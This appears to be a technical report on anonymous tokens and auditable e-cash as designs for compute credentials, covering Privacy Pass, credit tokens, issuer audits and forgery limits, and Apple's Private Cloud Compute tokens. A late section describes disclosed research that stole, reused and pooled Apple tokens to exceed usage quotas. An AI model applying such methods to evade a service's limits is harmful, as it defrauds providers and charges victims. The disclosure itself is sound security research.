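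Privacy also depends on who runs each role. One company may fill all three, and the signatures will still be blind. But if it issues a token to a named account at 9:00:00 and receives one from the same network address at 9:00:01, it can infer who is redeeming the token without breaking any cryptography. The architecture therefore calls for a delay between issuance and redemption, or for an anonymising network that hides the user's address. It also warns against identifying users by account when one company fills all three roles. Where the roles have separate operators, the architecture assumes that they don't pool their records but includes no way to enforce this.

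Celi and colleagues define two types of token for this system. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can check a blind RSA token. The other type is shorter, but checking it requires the issuer's private key. If compute licences were blind RSA tokens, a cloud provider or an inspector could check them without asking the authority that issued them.

Basic Privacy Pass tokens are awkward for metering. The IETF slides *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* list two drawbacks: each token must be issued separately, and the service can't limit how much one user does. If each token covered one small unit of work, a large job would need millions of them.

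### Credits that return hidden change

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a token that carries a balance. The user can spend part of the balance and receive a new token for the rest, without the issuer learning how much is left.

In the paper's example, an AI or other online service sells 1,000 credits at a time. The buyer picks a random number, called a nullifier, and sends the issuer a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. The issuer signs the commitment together with the amount, 1,000. At this stage the issuer knows who is buying and how many credits they are buying.

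Later the user makes a request that costs 50 credits. They reveal the nullifier and the amount, and give a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a signed token with that nullifier and at least 50 credits. They never show the signature, because the issuer could recognise it. They also send a new commitment to the remaining 950 credits and a fresh nullifier. The issuer records the old nullifier as used and signs the new commitment without opening it. The user now has a token for 950 credits that the issuer cannot connect to the purchase.

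The hard part is proving that the hidden balance isn't negative. The cryptography uses remainders again, so overspending by 50 credits would leave a balance that looked like an enormous positive number. To rule this out, the user commits separately to each binary digit of the new balance and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. A balance of 950, for example, is 1110110110 in binary, which has ten digits. A negative balance would wrap round to a number far too long to fit in ten digits.

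The proof gets longer with each extra binary digit in the balance, but it stays small enough to use for compute credits. If one credit stood for 10^18 FLOP, a balance of 10^26 FLOP would be 100 million credits, which fits in 27 binary digits. Under the draft's formula, the proof would then be 3,904 bytes long.

Many jobs have an unknown cost until they finish. The issuer can therefore accept a maximum payment and add the unused part to the change. A user with 950 credits might put up 50 for a request that turns out to need only 12. The issuer returns 38, and the new token holds:

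950 − 50 + 38 = 938

It can add the 38 to the sealed balance without opening it, because commitments of this kind can be added together.

The issuer does see the amount spent, the time, and a label called the context, which ties tokens to a particular service or period. If the issuer gives each customer a different label, it can track all of that customer's spending. The draft therefore requires services that want full unlinkability to share labels among customers.

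A user can also spend zero credits, which swaps the token for a fresh one with the same balance. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this as a safe way to pass a token to someone else, since the old holder can't use it afterwards and nobody can link the new token to the old. A compute regulator would see this as a loophole, because a developer could pass a KYC check, buy credits, and sell them to one that had failed the check.

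*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) fits these credits into the Privacy Pass roles. The issuer and the service must be the same organisation, because checking a payment requires the issuer's private key. If compute credentials used this design, the licensing authority would have to check every payment itself, so it would see the time and size of each one.

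A user also has to wait for the change from one payment before making another with the same balance. The delay is deliberate because it stops a group of people from sharing one token and using it all at once, though someone with several separate balances can still use them in parallel. It also lets the service cut off a user it can't identify, by refusing to return the change. In the example, the user would lose all 950 credits.

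The draft acknowledges that users have no cryptographic remedy if the issuer doesn't return their change. For compute, separating the issuer from the regulator, as suggested earlier, would help because the issuer would have to return the change unless the regulator ordered it not to.

### Deposits that cover an unknown bill

Crapis and Buterin's 2026 design handles variable costs without making the user wait. The user picks a secret k, then pays a deposit into a smart contract along with a hash of k, which the contract adds to a public list. Each request uses the next numbered ticket, starting from i = 0. The user attaches a zero-knowledge proof that their hash is somewhere on the list and that their money covers the ticket:

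(i + 1) · Cmax ≤ D + R

D is the deposit, Cmax is the most one request can cost, and R is the total refunded so far. When a request costs less than Cmax, the provider signs a refund for the difference. The user adds the refund to R privately, so the provider never sees the total.

Suppose a user deposits $10, and each request can cost up to $0.50 but gets a $0.40 refund, so it really costs $0.10. Before any refunds arrive, the deposit covers 20 tickets, and the user can send all 20 requests at once. Their refunds total $8, which raises the limit to $18, or 36 tickets. By continuing to collect refunds, the user can make 96 requests in total. At the last one, 96 tickets at $0.50 come to $48, exactly the $10 deposit plus $38 from 95 refunds. The 96 requests cost $9.60, and the remaining $0.40 can't pay for another because it is less than the $0.50 maximum.

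The provider can use the straight line to catch anyone who reuses a ticket. In this design x is a hash of the request, and a is a hash of k and the ticket number. The nullifier is a hash of a. If a connection drops and the user resends the identical request, both copies give the same point and reveal nothing new. If the user attaches the same ticket to two different requests, the provider has two points and can solve for k. Anyone who knows k can claim the deposit.

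For a user who reuses a ticket, the loss of privacy may be a worse penalty than the loss of the deposit. Someone who learns k can recompute the nullifier for every ticket the user ever had, and the provider can match those nullifiers against its records. The formulas therefore imply that a single reuse exposes the user's whole history, though Crapis and Buterin don't discuss this at length.

One commenter pointed out that a user could exploit the penalty by getting some work done, publishing their own k, and reclaiming the deposit before the provider had collected any payment. The commenter suggested locking the money for a while so that the provider could file its claim.

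#### A deposit the provider can burn but not keep

The mathematics can detect double spending, but not a request to an AI model for help building a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, which users can lose for breaking the provider's rules. The provider can destroy this deposit by sending it to an address that nobody controls, but can't keep it. If it could, it would profit from accusing innocent users, who couldn't easily defend themselves without giving up their anonymity.

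Each burn appears on the public blockchain with the nullifier of the offending request, so outsiders can count how often a provider burns deposits. They would find it harder to judge whether a burn was justified, because evidence is optional and good evidence might include the user's private request. A provider that carelessly burns an innocent user's deposit may lose that customer, but it loses nothing else.

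The mechanism also has a gap. The contract receives a nullifier and must burn the matching deposit, but the rest of the design is meant to stop anyone from matching the two. One possible fix is to make users prove, before withdrawing the second deposit, that none of their tickets produced a burned nullifier.

The principle also applies to compute, whether or not this mechanism works. An authority that cancels a developer's licences for misconduct shouldn't be able to resell them or keep the fee.

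#### What the replies found

The first deposit's refunds also depend on the provider's honesty. The provider reports what each request cost, and an anonymous user can't dispute the figure without revealing who they are. One commenter, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, proposed flat prices instead. Users would choose a maximum reply length from a few fixed sizes, such as 256 or 512 text tokens, and pay the full price for that size. He estimated that unused capacity would add 20–40% to the cost, but the provider would have no refund to misreport, and billing records wouldn't distinguish between users who chose the same size.

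The same commenter found a more serious fault in an alternative version of the protocol. In the original, each proof has to check every refund the user has ever received, so the work grows with every request. The alternative replaced the refunds with a single encrypted total, which the provider updated and signed each time and the user sent back with the next request. The provider couldn't read the total, but it could recognise it as the one it had just signed, and so link the two requests. In a simulation, the commenter rebuilt each user's full chain of requests from the provider's records. Crapis then added a step that changes the encrypted total's appearance before each use.

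### Which of these are standards?

Only basic Privacy Pass has become an IETF Proposed Standard. Celi and colleagues published its issuance protocols as RFC 9578 in June 2024. The IETF also approved the architecture document, RFC 9576, but as an informational document.

The documents on Anonymous Credit Tokens are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which carry no endorsement. The versions of 13 February 2026 were set to expire on 17 August 2026. Even so, Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Google and Cloudflare were exploring the tokens as a way to limit requests from AI agents. Meunier (2026), in the August draft *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow*, describes a more general way for a service to send something back when a user redeems a token.

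A rival design got further before it failed. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a user can show a fixed number of times without the showings being linkable. The Privacy Pass working group adopted it. On 22 July 2026 the group stopped work because it couldn't find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The drafts expired in September.

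The group's concern was that someone could store today's records and identify the users years later. Anonymous Credit Tokens offer better protection against this. A quantum computer could forge them, but Schlesinger and Katz state that it still couldn't link a payment to a purchase. An issuer could respond to forgery by switching to a new scheme, but it could never make old records private again.

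Crapis and Buterin's protocol is a proposal on a research forum. A developer in the same discussion has built a demonstration of most of it, but not the part that punishes double spending.

### What stays hidden, and from whom

The schemes hide different things, and each has conditions that a user could easily overlook.

| Scheme | What it hides | From whom | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA token | Which issuance produced the token | Issuer and service, even if they cooperate | Many users share the key, and times and network addresses don't identify the user |
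| Offline coin with a line | Who spent it | Shops and the bank | Issuance was blind, and the user spends the coin only once |
| Privacy Pass with separate operators | The user's identity, and which service they visit | The service can't see the identity, and the attester can't see the service | Operators don't pool records, and the issuer serves more than one service |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | Links between purchases and payments, and the balance | The issuer, which is also the service | Users share a context label, and times, amounts and addresses don't identify them |
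| API credits | Which depositor sent a request, and which requests share a sender | The provider and anyone reading the blockchain | The hashes and proofs are secure, and the user never puts one ticket on two requests |

Blind RSA and Anonymous Credit Tokens hide the link between issuance and redemption even from someone with unlimited computing power. The API credits offer a weaker guarantee because they rely on hashes that nobody can reverse in practice. Their deposits are also public, and one reply to Crapis and Buterin noted that an observer can often trace a deposit to a named person through the exchange that sold the cryptocurrency. The observer then learns who has paid for private AI access, but not what they asked.

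None of the schemes hides the work itself. A provider that runs an AI model normally reads the request, and users may reveal their identity through what they write or patterns in their traffic. A large training run is even harder to disguise.

An issuer can limit how many tokens each recipient gets even if checking a token doesn't reveal who received it. In Chaum's scheme, the bank knows which customer is asking for a signature, so it can stop signing after, say, ten coins. A compute authority could cap each developer's licences the same way without learning when the developer uses them. If a separate attester hides the developer's name from the authority, the attester has to enforce the cap.

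These protections only stop users from forging tokens. In the RSA scheme, users can't make tokens without the secret key, and Schlesinger and Katz base their scheme on a different mathematical problem that they assume is hard. But the issuer has the key, so it can secretly sign as many tokens as it likes, and blinding makes the extra ones look exactly like the rest.

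## How can an issuer be audited when it cannot see who spends its tokens?

In *Auditable, Anonymous Electronic Cash*, Sander and Ta-Shma (1999) identified a flaw in most anonymous payment systems of the time: the issuer could sign tokens without recording them. A bank could secretly sign extra coins to make loans it couldn't back, or to help launder money, and its books would still look sound. An employee or hacker who copied the bank's signing key could do the same without the bank knowing.

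When the thief at Resolv minted 80 million tokens, anyone could see them on the public ledger. Blind-signed tokens have no such ledger, so the issuer's main evidence of forgery is the number of tokens redeemed.

### How long a forgery can stay hidden

Suppose an issuer has recorded 10,000 tokens. Honest users have redeemed 6,000 of them and still hold the other 4,000. A thief with the key signs 4,000 more and redeems them all. The issuer has now accepted 10,000 tokens, exactly as many as it recorded, so its books show nothing wrong. It can be certain of a forgery only when an honest user redeems the 10,001st. In general:

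forgeries that can go unnoticed = tokens issued − tokens honestly redeemed

Even then, the issuer can't tell which of the 10,000 were forged, because blinding stops it from recognising the honest ones.

Lost and unused tokens make forgeries harder to detect. If honest users never redeem 500 of their tokens, a careful thief could redeem 500 forgeries undetected. Expiry dates don't help, because the issuer counts expired tokens by subtracting the number redeemed from the number issued, and each redeemed forgery lowers that count.

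An issuer might suspect forgery sooner if tokens came back unusually fast. *eCash 2.0*, Chaum and Moser's design for a central bank's digital currency, describes "statistical outflows" as the first visible sign of forgery in Chaum's original system. The bank would then have to suspend the currency, recall every unspent coin and issue new ones.

With compute, the damage would already be done. If each token covered 10^22 FLOP, the 4,000 forgeries would allow 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU's threshold for a model with high-impact capabilities.

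### Every token needs a record

Under Sander and Ta-Shma's definition, a system is auditable if its coins match its withdrawal records one to one. A coin is anything that the bank has accepted or would accept, and each record contains at least the identity of the person who withdrew a coin. The match doesn't require knowing which coin belongs to which record, and nobody can know this in an anonymous system. An auditor who counts 10,000 records only needs to be sure that there are no more than 10,000 coins.

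This definition controls how many tokens exist but not who gets them. A bank could still record a withdrawal by an invented customer, so an auditor would have to look for the payment that should accompany it. This suggests that an auditor of compute credentials would have to check that each recorded developer existed, had passed its KYC check and was within its cap.

Sander and Ta-Shma also want the bank to be able to cancel any coin that it would otherwise accept, however the holder obtained it, because a criminal could blackmail a bank into signing coins irregularly or handing over its key. A bank that relies on blind signatures couldn't identify those coins afterwards and would have to cancel everything signed with that key. A compute authority would have the same problem if an official took a bribe to approve a batch of credentials.

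Earlier researchers had dealt with these attacks by appointing trustees who could unmask any user's payments. Sander and Ta-Shma wanted to stop the attacks without giving anybody that power.

### A public tree instead of a secret key

Shops need a way to recognise a bank's valid coins. Sander and Ta-Shma chose a hash tree, which condenses the list of all valid coins into one short number called the root. Shops then don't need access to the full list, which would be an enormous file, and the bank doesn't need to sign each coin with a key that somebody could steal.

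Each leaf of the tree stands for one coin. The bank hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only the root is left. Here is a tree with four leaves, using a toy hash:

h(x, y) = the remainder when 3x + 7y is divided by 101

If the leaves are 12, 40, 30 and 8, the bank computes:

h(12, 40) = 13

h(30, 8) = 45

root = h(13, 45) = 51

The bank publishes 51. The owner of the third leaf, 30, can prove it is in the tree by supplying two other numbers, 8 and 13. A shop computes h(30, 8) = 45, then h(13, 45) = 51, which matches the published number. The same calculation with a made-up leaf of 31 would give 48 and then 72, which does not match.

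This hash is so simple that anyone could work backwards from 51 to a fake leaf, which nobody can feasibly do with a real hash. The proof stays short in a big tree because each extra level doubles the number of leaves. A tree with a billion coins has 30 levels, so the owner of a coin needs only 30 numbers.

If users showed their leaves to shops, the bank could look up who had withdrawn each one. So they keep the leaf and the path secret and give a zero-knowledge proof instead. The full sequence is:

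1. The user picks a secret serial number and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank knows who the user is and takes a dollar from their account.
2. The bank puts the commitment in an empty leaf and records the withdrawal.
3. The bank publishes the new root and sends the user the other numbers on the path.
4. At a shop, the user reveals the serial number and proves that some leaf under the published root contains it.
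5. The shop passes the serial number and proof to the bank, which checks that the number is new and pays the shop.

The serial number is a nullifier, in the terms used earlier. The commitment also contains the user's identity, which the bank can recover by the straight-line method if the user spends the coin twice.

This bank has no key for a thief to steal. To make a coin that shops would accept, a thief or a member of the bank's staff would have to add a leaf to the tree, which changes the root and leaves an entry for the auditor to count. But everybody has to see the same root, or the bank could give one shop the root of a different tree with extra leaves. Sander and Ta-Shma suggest printing the root in the *New York Times* or copying it to many places.

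#### Fresh roots and cancelled coins

The root changes every time the bank issues coins, so shops and users need updates. Sander and Ta-Shma reduce this burden by starting a new tree each minute and joining trees of equal size in pairs. Two one-minute trees become a two-minute tree, two of those become a four-minute tree, and so on. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, fewer than 2^26, so there are at most 26 current roots at any point in that time.

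A shop can ignore the smallest trees. If it skips the six smallest sizes, it needs an update only every 64 minutes, but it must reject coins less than 64 minutes old. The users' updates are short and the same for everyone in a given tree, so the bank can broadcast them.

Cancelling a coin takes more work. Suppose the bank cancels the third leaf by replacing the 30 with a 0. It recomputes h(0, 8) = 56 and then the root, h(13, 56) = 27. The cancelled coin's path still leads to 51, which shops no longer accept. But the owner of the first leaf now needs a 56 in place of the 45. In a tree with a billion coins, the bank would have to send new numbers to the owners of all the others to cancel one. Sander and Ta-Shma expected banks to do this only in extreme cases. Cancelling also does not help if somebody has already spent the coin, or if a shop is still using the old root.

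The zero-knowledge proof used the most computing resources in 1999. The user has to show that every hash on the path is correct without revealing any of the inputs. Sander and Ta-Shma called their system "theoretically efficient but not yet practical" and left a practical version as an open problem. They considered another method with much shorter proofs, but whoever set it up would learn a secret that allowed unlimited counterfeiting.

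### What has become practical since

Proofs of this kind now run on ordinary computers. *NickPay, an Auditable, Privacy-Preserving, Nickname-Based Payment System* (2025) describes Zerocash, an anonymous payment design that combines hash trees with zero-knowledge proofs and needs no bank. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used that design for payments since 2016.

A hash tree guarantees auditability only if the proofs are sound, because a flawed proof system can let unrecorded tokens back in. In 2019 Zcash's developers disclosed that they had found and fixed a flaw in its proof system that would have let an attacker create coins from nothing. They saw no sign that anybody had used it, but they couldn't be sure because the payments were private. Their evidence came partly from comparing the coins that had entered the private part of the system with those that had left. A blind-signing bank relies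 on the same kind of comparison between redemptions and issuance, which can miss forged tokens in the same way.

Chaum and Moser avoid the heavy proofs. Their central bank still signs coins blindly, but it also keeps a list of hashes, one for each coin issued and not yet redeemed. The user's phone encrypts the hash of its new coin in several layers and sends it through a mix network, a chain of servers that each remove one layer and shuffle the batch so that nobody can match the hashes to the withdrawals. When a shop deposits a coin, the bank checks the signature, looks for the hash on the list and deletes it.

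A thief with the bank's key could sign a coin, but its hash wouldn't be on the list. If the bank publishes the list on a blockchain, anyone can also count the outstanding coins, but users' privacy now depends on the servers keeping their shuffles secret. Counterfeiters could still try to slip false hashes into the mix, and Chaum and Moser rely on random checks by customers to catch them. An auditor could help by comparing the number of hashes that came out of the mix with the number of withdrawals.

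### An auditor with a copy of the books

GNU Taler, a free-software payment system that uses blind-signed coins, has an outside auditor check the issuer's accounts. According to its *Auditor Operator Manual*, the auditor needs a continuously updated copy of the issuer's database and read-only access to the issuer's bank transactions. The auditor then checks the signatures, adds up the amounts and works out how much money the issuer should have in the bank. Because a dishonest issuer might delete or change old records, the auditor keeps a second copy of the database in which those records stay intact.

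The most serious alarm, called an emergency, means that users have deposited more coins of some denomination than the issuer recorded issuing. According to Grothoff's *Auditor RESTful API*, the usual cause is a key that somebody has stolen or worked out from the public key. The software compares both the number of coins and their total value, because users can spend part of a coin.

After an emergency, the issuer revokes the key. Honest users can get a refund on unspent coins by revealing the blinding factor, which ties each coin to a recorded withdrawal. Dold and Grothoff, in *Surviving Private Key Compromise in Electronic Payment Systems*, note that this limits the loss to the value of the legitimate coins signed with that key. In the earlier example, the issuer pays for 10,000 deposits and then refunds the 4,000 honest coins still in wallets, so it loses the value of 4,000 coins. Taler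 also replaces its keys often and deletes the old ones, so fewer coins are at risk under each key.

A compute authority could use the same kind of alarm and issue new credentials to honest developers, but it couldn't undo work already done with forged ones.

#### Deposits that go missing

An issuer could also cheat by leaving deposits out of its database, either to avoid paying a shop or to let a customer spend the same coin again. Taler's issuer has to sign a confirmation of each deposit, and shops send a random sample of these confirmations to the auditor. If shops reported 5% of them and the issuer hid 100 deposits, the chance of the auditor receiving at least one of the missing confirmations would be:

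1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If the issuer hid only ten deposits, the chance of detection would fall to about 40%. Spot checks therefore work well against large-scale fraud but can easily miss an occasional favour for a friend.

The issuer signs confirmations with a separate key, which creates a new risk if that key is stolen. The thief could spend coins twice and forge confirmations that make the issuer appear to have hidden the deposits. Dold and Grothoff note that the auditor would detect the double spending but couldn't tell who was responsible, and would probably blame the issuer. Regular reports from shops limit the damage, since the issuer can change the key once it sees confirmations it never signed.

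Taler's auditor also checks for payments that the issuer is holding back. The issuer must give a reason, such as an incomplete KYC check, and the software compares that reason with the other records. Grothoff leaves it to a person to judge whether the delay is justified. A compute authority that delayed a developer's credentials could likewise be required to give a reason that can be checked against its records.

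#### What the auditor can miss

The auditor still cannot detect forged coins if they number no more than the genuine coins left unredeemed. It can also miss problems while its systems are down, which GNU Taler calls a window of opportunity for fraud. The auditor's database also contains customers' withdrawals and shops' income. Blinding still hides which customer paid which shop, but for compute, a list of who obtained credentials and when could be commercially sensitive by itself.

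Taler has another gap where users swap old coins for new ones, for example to get change that nobody can trace. The auditor should make some swaps of its own to test whether the issuer reports all of the new coins, but the manual says the code for this has not yet been written. *Private Electronic Payments with Self-Custody and Zero-Knowledge Verified Reissuance* (2024) proposes policing such swaps with an audit log and zero-knowledge proofs, which together let a payer show that their token was created in the same step that destroyed others of equal value. Somebody would still have to count the tokens initially put into circulation.

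### Lists that the users check

Cashu is a form of blind-signed electronic cash backed by bitcoin. It has no official auditor, so *A Proof of Liabilities Scheme for Ecash Mints*, by a developer known as callebtc, proposes that users audit the issuers. Each issuer would regularly publish every blind signature it had made and the secret number from every token it had redeemed. Anyone could then subtract redemptions from issuance to find how much the issuer owes, and compare that with its bitcoin reserves.

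A dishonest issuer could try to make that amount look smaller by leaving some signatures off the issuance list, but any user whose signature was missing could publish it with proof that it came from the issuer. The user would give up the privacy of only that one token.

The issuer could also pad the redemption list with tokens that nobody had redeemed. Suppose it issued 1,000 tokens in January, and users have redeemed 900. It adds 60 fake redemptions and reports that only 40 tokens are outstanding. Users can expose the fraud by producing 41 unspent January tokens between them. But if 70 of the 100 outstanding tokens were on lost phones, users could produce only 30, which is too few to expose it.

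To shrink this margin, the issuer would change its keys on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly. Wallets would refuse tokens signed with old keys, so everyone would have to swap them for new ones. The total outstanding under January's keys could then only fall, and each fake redemption would become riskier as that total approached zero. callebtc compares this to a periodic bank run. In the example, old tokens stay redeemable for 24 months.

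The lists don't show whether the issuer paid. It could accept a token, add it to the redemption list and never send the bitcoin, and the user would have no way to prove it. The scheme also depends on enough users downloading and checking the lists.

This dependence on users would be a bigger weakness for compute credentials than for money. Holders of money have a reason to complain about extra tokens, which could leave their own unbacked. A developer loses much less if the authority secretly gives a credential to someone else. Only the developer who receives it could point out that it is missing from the issuance list, and that developer benefits from keeping quiet. Other developers would notice only if its redemption pushed the outstanding total below the number of credentials they still held.

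### Dispensers that hand out the same coin twice

In some systems, several organisations hand out tokens. *Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes machines that stock coins from a bank and dispense them to users offline. A dishonest machine might give the same coin to two people. An ordinary signature from the machine would make this easy to trace but would also reveal where each user withdrew their money.

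One solution is a voucher that ties each coin to both the machine that issued it and the user. The voucher contains a number that combines the machine's identity with a secret belonging to the coin and a commitment made by the user. A single voucher doesn't reveal who either is, but if the machine issues the same coin to another user and both users spend it, the bank can identify the machine the same way it identifies a user who spends a coin twice.

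The machine might also try to charge a user without handing over a coin. It must therefore first sign a promise containing the voucher and a sealed version of the coin. The user then signs a receipt, and the machine opens the seal. If it doesn't, the user sends the signed promise to the bank, which doesn't charge them and will recognise the coin if anyone tries to spend it.

The coins are about 1 kilobyte each, which Chakraborti and colleagues compare with about 19 kilobytes for a leading scheme in which users can pass coins among themselves. Every operation takes less than 100 milliseconds, even on modest hardware.

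The bank finds out only after both coins come back. In the meantime, a machine colluding with a user could give that user a huge number of coins, wipe its memory and never contact the bank again. The bank would notice the missing receipts but might never identify the user. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest limiting each machine's stock, which would work like a minting allowance, and adding safeguards such as cameras.

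For compute, an international body could mint credentials and national offices could dispense them, though this is an inference from the design. This arrangement would catch an office that gave the same credential to two developers, but it wouldn't catch the international body minting too many. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the bank follows the rules, though it may try to learn about its customers. Schemes such as *Compact and Divisible E-Cash with Threshold Issuance* (2023) require a quorum of signers to issue coins. If enough signers colluded, they could still mint unrecorded tokens.

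| Design | Misconduct it exposes or blocks | Misconduct it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public hash tree | Blocks any token without a leaf, even if a thief controls the issuer's computers | Recorded tokens for invented or ineligible users, and forgeries that exploit a faulty proof system |
| Blind signatures plus a published list of hashes | Blocks tokens signed with a stolen key | False hashes that nobody notices entering the mix |
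| Auditor with a copy of the books | Redemptions above recorded issuance, hidden deposits and unexplained delays in payment | Forgeries that fit within the unredeemed tokens |
| Published lists that users check | Missing signatures if the recipient complains, and fake redemptions beyond the number of lost tokens | Refusal to pay, and secret tokens for accomplices while the totals still fit |
| Offline dispensers with vouchers | A dispenser that issues one coin twice | Excess minting by the bank, and a dispenser that colludes with a user and disappears |

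Only the tree and the published list of hashes can stop an unrecorded token at redemption. That makes them the better models for compute, where a refund can't repair the damage.

### If the signature scheme itself fails

An attacker usually has to steal a key, but an advance in mathematics could remove that need. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, so outsiders can't tell whether any token system relies on them.

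The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

If an issuer's signature scheme failed, anyone who knew the method could mint tokens. Replacing the key, the usual response to a theft, would not help because the new key would fall to the same attack. Chaum and Moser made this point about quantum computers, and it applies to any general break. An auditor like Taler's would eventually report the forgery, but the issuer would need a different scheme to restart safely. The published list of hashes would give better protection, because a forger would still need a coin whose hash was on it.

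Sander and Ta-Shma's bank signs nothing, but a mathematical advance could still break their design. Its security depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. The problem is to find the power to which a known number was raised, given only the remainder after dividing the result by another known number. Anyone who could solve it could open one commitment to many different serial numbers and spend a single recorded coin repeatedly. The auditor would count the right number of leaves while the bank paid out too much. A modern version could avoid this weakness by building its commitments and proofs from hashes.

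An issuer of blind tokens can't simply adopt one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, because none of them covers blind signatures. The IETF's abandoned work on rate-limited credentials shows how hard it is to find a good replacement. Newer schemes can also prove weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

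The US National Security Agency has urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to prepare to change algorithms. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends more on agility than on faith in any one algorithm. A token issuer would therefore need to mark each token with the scheme that produced it and make sure that whoever accepts tokens can install a new scheme. Short expiry dates would also help, because the issuer can't retire a broken scheme without cancelling or replacing every token that still depends on it.

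## Do anonymous tokens already control access to AI inference?

Apple, Google and Meta each run a consumer AI service that accepts a request only if it comes with an anonymous token. These services are the closest working examples of a compute credential whose issuer can't see who spends it.

### Apple's two tokens

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple devices. The device handles some jobs itself, such as proofreading, and sends harder ones, such as summarising an email, to Apple's servers. *Private Cloud Compute* describes these servers, which Apple introduced in 2024 and designed so that even its own staff can't read the requests.

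Apple doesn't charge for the service, so it needs a way to stop people from overusing it. Most companies would count requests against an account, but Apple didn't want to know whose request it was handling. It uses two kinds of token instead, both based on Privacy Pass and blind RSA signatures. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, set out the steps:

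1. The device proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible to use the servers.
2. The Identity Service blindly signs a longer-lived token for the device.
3. The device sends this token to Apple's Token Granting Service through a relay, which another company runs and which hides the device's network address.
4. The Token Granting Service checks the longer-lived token and blindly signs a batch of single-use tokens.
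5. To make a request, the device encrypts it together with the longer-lived token, attaches a single-use token on the outside, and sends everything through the relay.
6. Apple's gateway checks the single-use token and passes the request to a server that can decrypt it.

The longer-lived token lets a device obtain a limited number of single-use tokens. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, suspect that Apple added the single-use tokens because a device that showed the same longer-lived token with every request would be easy to track, even without a name.

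### How much one device may use

Both research teams worked out Apple's limits by testing their own devices. Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac's target stock is about 50 single-use tokens. These generally expired in about 12 hours, while the longer-lived tokens lasted several days.

Each signing key is valid for a fixed period, and every token that Apple signed with it expires when the key does. Neither kind of token contains its own expiry date, which suits an anonymous system because an individual date could help the issuer recognise a token. But each key has to cover enough users to hide any one of them. Apple has hundreds of millions of users, so even a 12-hour key is enough. A compute authority with twenty licensed developers might sign for only one or two of them in 12 hours, so it would have to use each key for much longer to hide anyone, and stolen credentials would also stay valid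 for longer.

Apple also sets a daily quota, which it enforces by refusing to issue more single-use tokens until roughly the next day. Dittmar and colleagues measured the quota at about 1,000 requests for each longer-lived token, while Zhou and colleagues put it at several million text tokens per user. Both figures could be right if a typical request is a few thousand text tokens long, but one enormous request would use up far more of a text-token quota than of a request quota.

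Dittmar and colleagues also triggered a slower check that disabled a longer-lived token for one to two months. It took as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day, and they suspect that Apple periodically looks for tokens with unusual use. Apple can therefore penalise heavy use without learning who is responsible.

The quota applies per token, though, not per person. One device could obtain six longer-lived tokens in a row before Apple stopped issuing them. Dittmar and colleagues pooled tokens from devices in their lab and sent more than 40,000 requests with just over 60 longer-lived tokens, enough to run standard benchmarks on a model that Apple offers only for specific tasks. A cap on each holder of a compute licence would have the same weakness if a developer could register several subsidiaries and collect an allowance for each, so the KYC check would have to look for common ownership.

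### Tokens that worked on the wrong device

The main finding of Zhou and colleagues was that nothing tied the tokens to the device Apple had issued them to. A second Mac could use them, and Apple counted the usage against the first Mac's owner. In one test, a second Mac that had used up its own quota regained access immediately. In another, the owner's Mac showed a message that Apple Intelligence was currently unavailable, which most people would take for an ordinary outage. Owners could not cancel their tokens and had to wait for them to expire.

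Apple confirmed the problem, paid the researchers a bounty, and issued a fix in macOS 26.2 that made the tokens harder to steal. Zhou and colleagues considered the fix incomplete, and Apple was working on further patches when they published in April 2026.

Dittmar and colleagues independently found that Apple's servers accepted tokens from a different Mac. They also got Apple to accept the same "one-time" token two to five times. According to their conference slides, Apple responded to their report by clarifying its documentation but did not change the protocol or its checks.

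The two faults affect an issuer's books differently. If somebody steals a token and uses it once, the wrong person benefits, but the totals still agree because Apple has issued one token and redeemed one. If Apple accepts a token five times, the totals no longer agree, and someone with 50 tokens could make 250 requests. Dittmar and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but several gateways may keep separate lists of used tokens and take a while to share them.

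#### What anonymity takes away

A company that knows its customers can defend against stolen credentials by noticing a login from an unfamiliar country or a sudden jump in usage, warning the customer, and cancelling the old key. Apple deliberately hides the user's identity and location from itself, so it can do none of this. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hiding the user's identity doesn't make a service secure, and that a token meant for one user must be cryptographically tied to that user.

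One way to make that tie would be to keep a secret key in the device's hardware and require proof of it with every token. An ordinary signature from that key would let Apple recognise the device each time, defeating the purpose of the blind signatures. The device would instead need a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the right key for the token, without revealing which key it is.

Apple's design already includes a weaker tie. Each single-use token contains a hash of the longer-lived token and a random number, so a server that has all three can confirm that they belong together. Apple wrote in its documentation that its servers made this check, but Dittmar and colleagues found that they didn't. The check would catch somebody who had copied only the single-use tokens, but not somebody who had copied both kinds. It also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who collected these values could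 tell which requests came from the same longer-lived token. Apple reduces that risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

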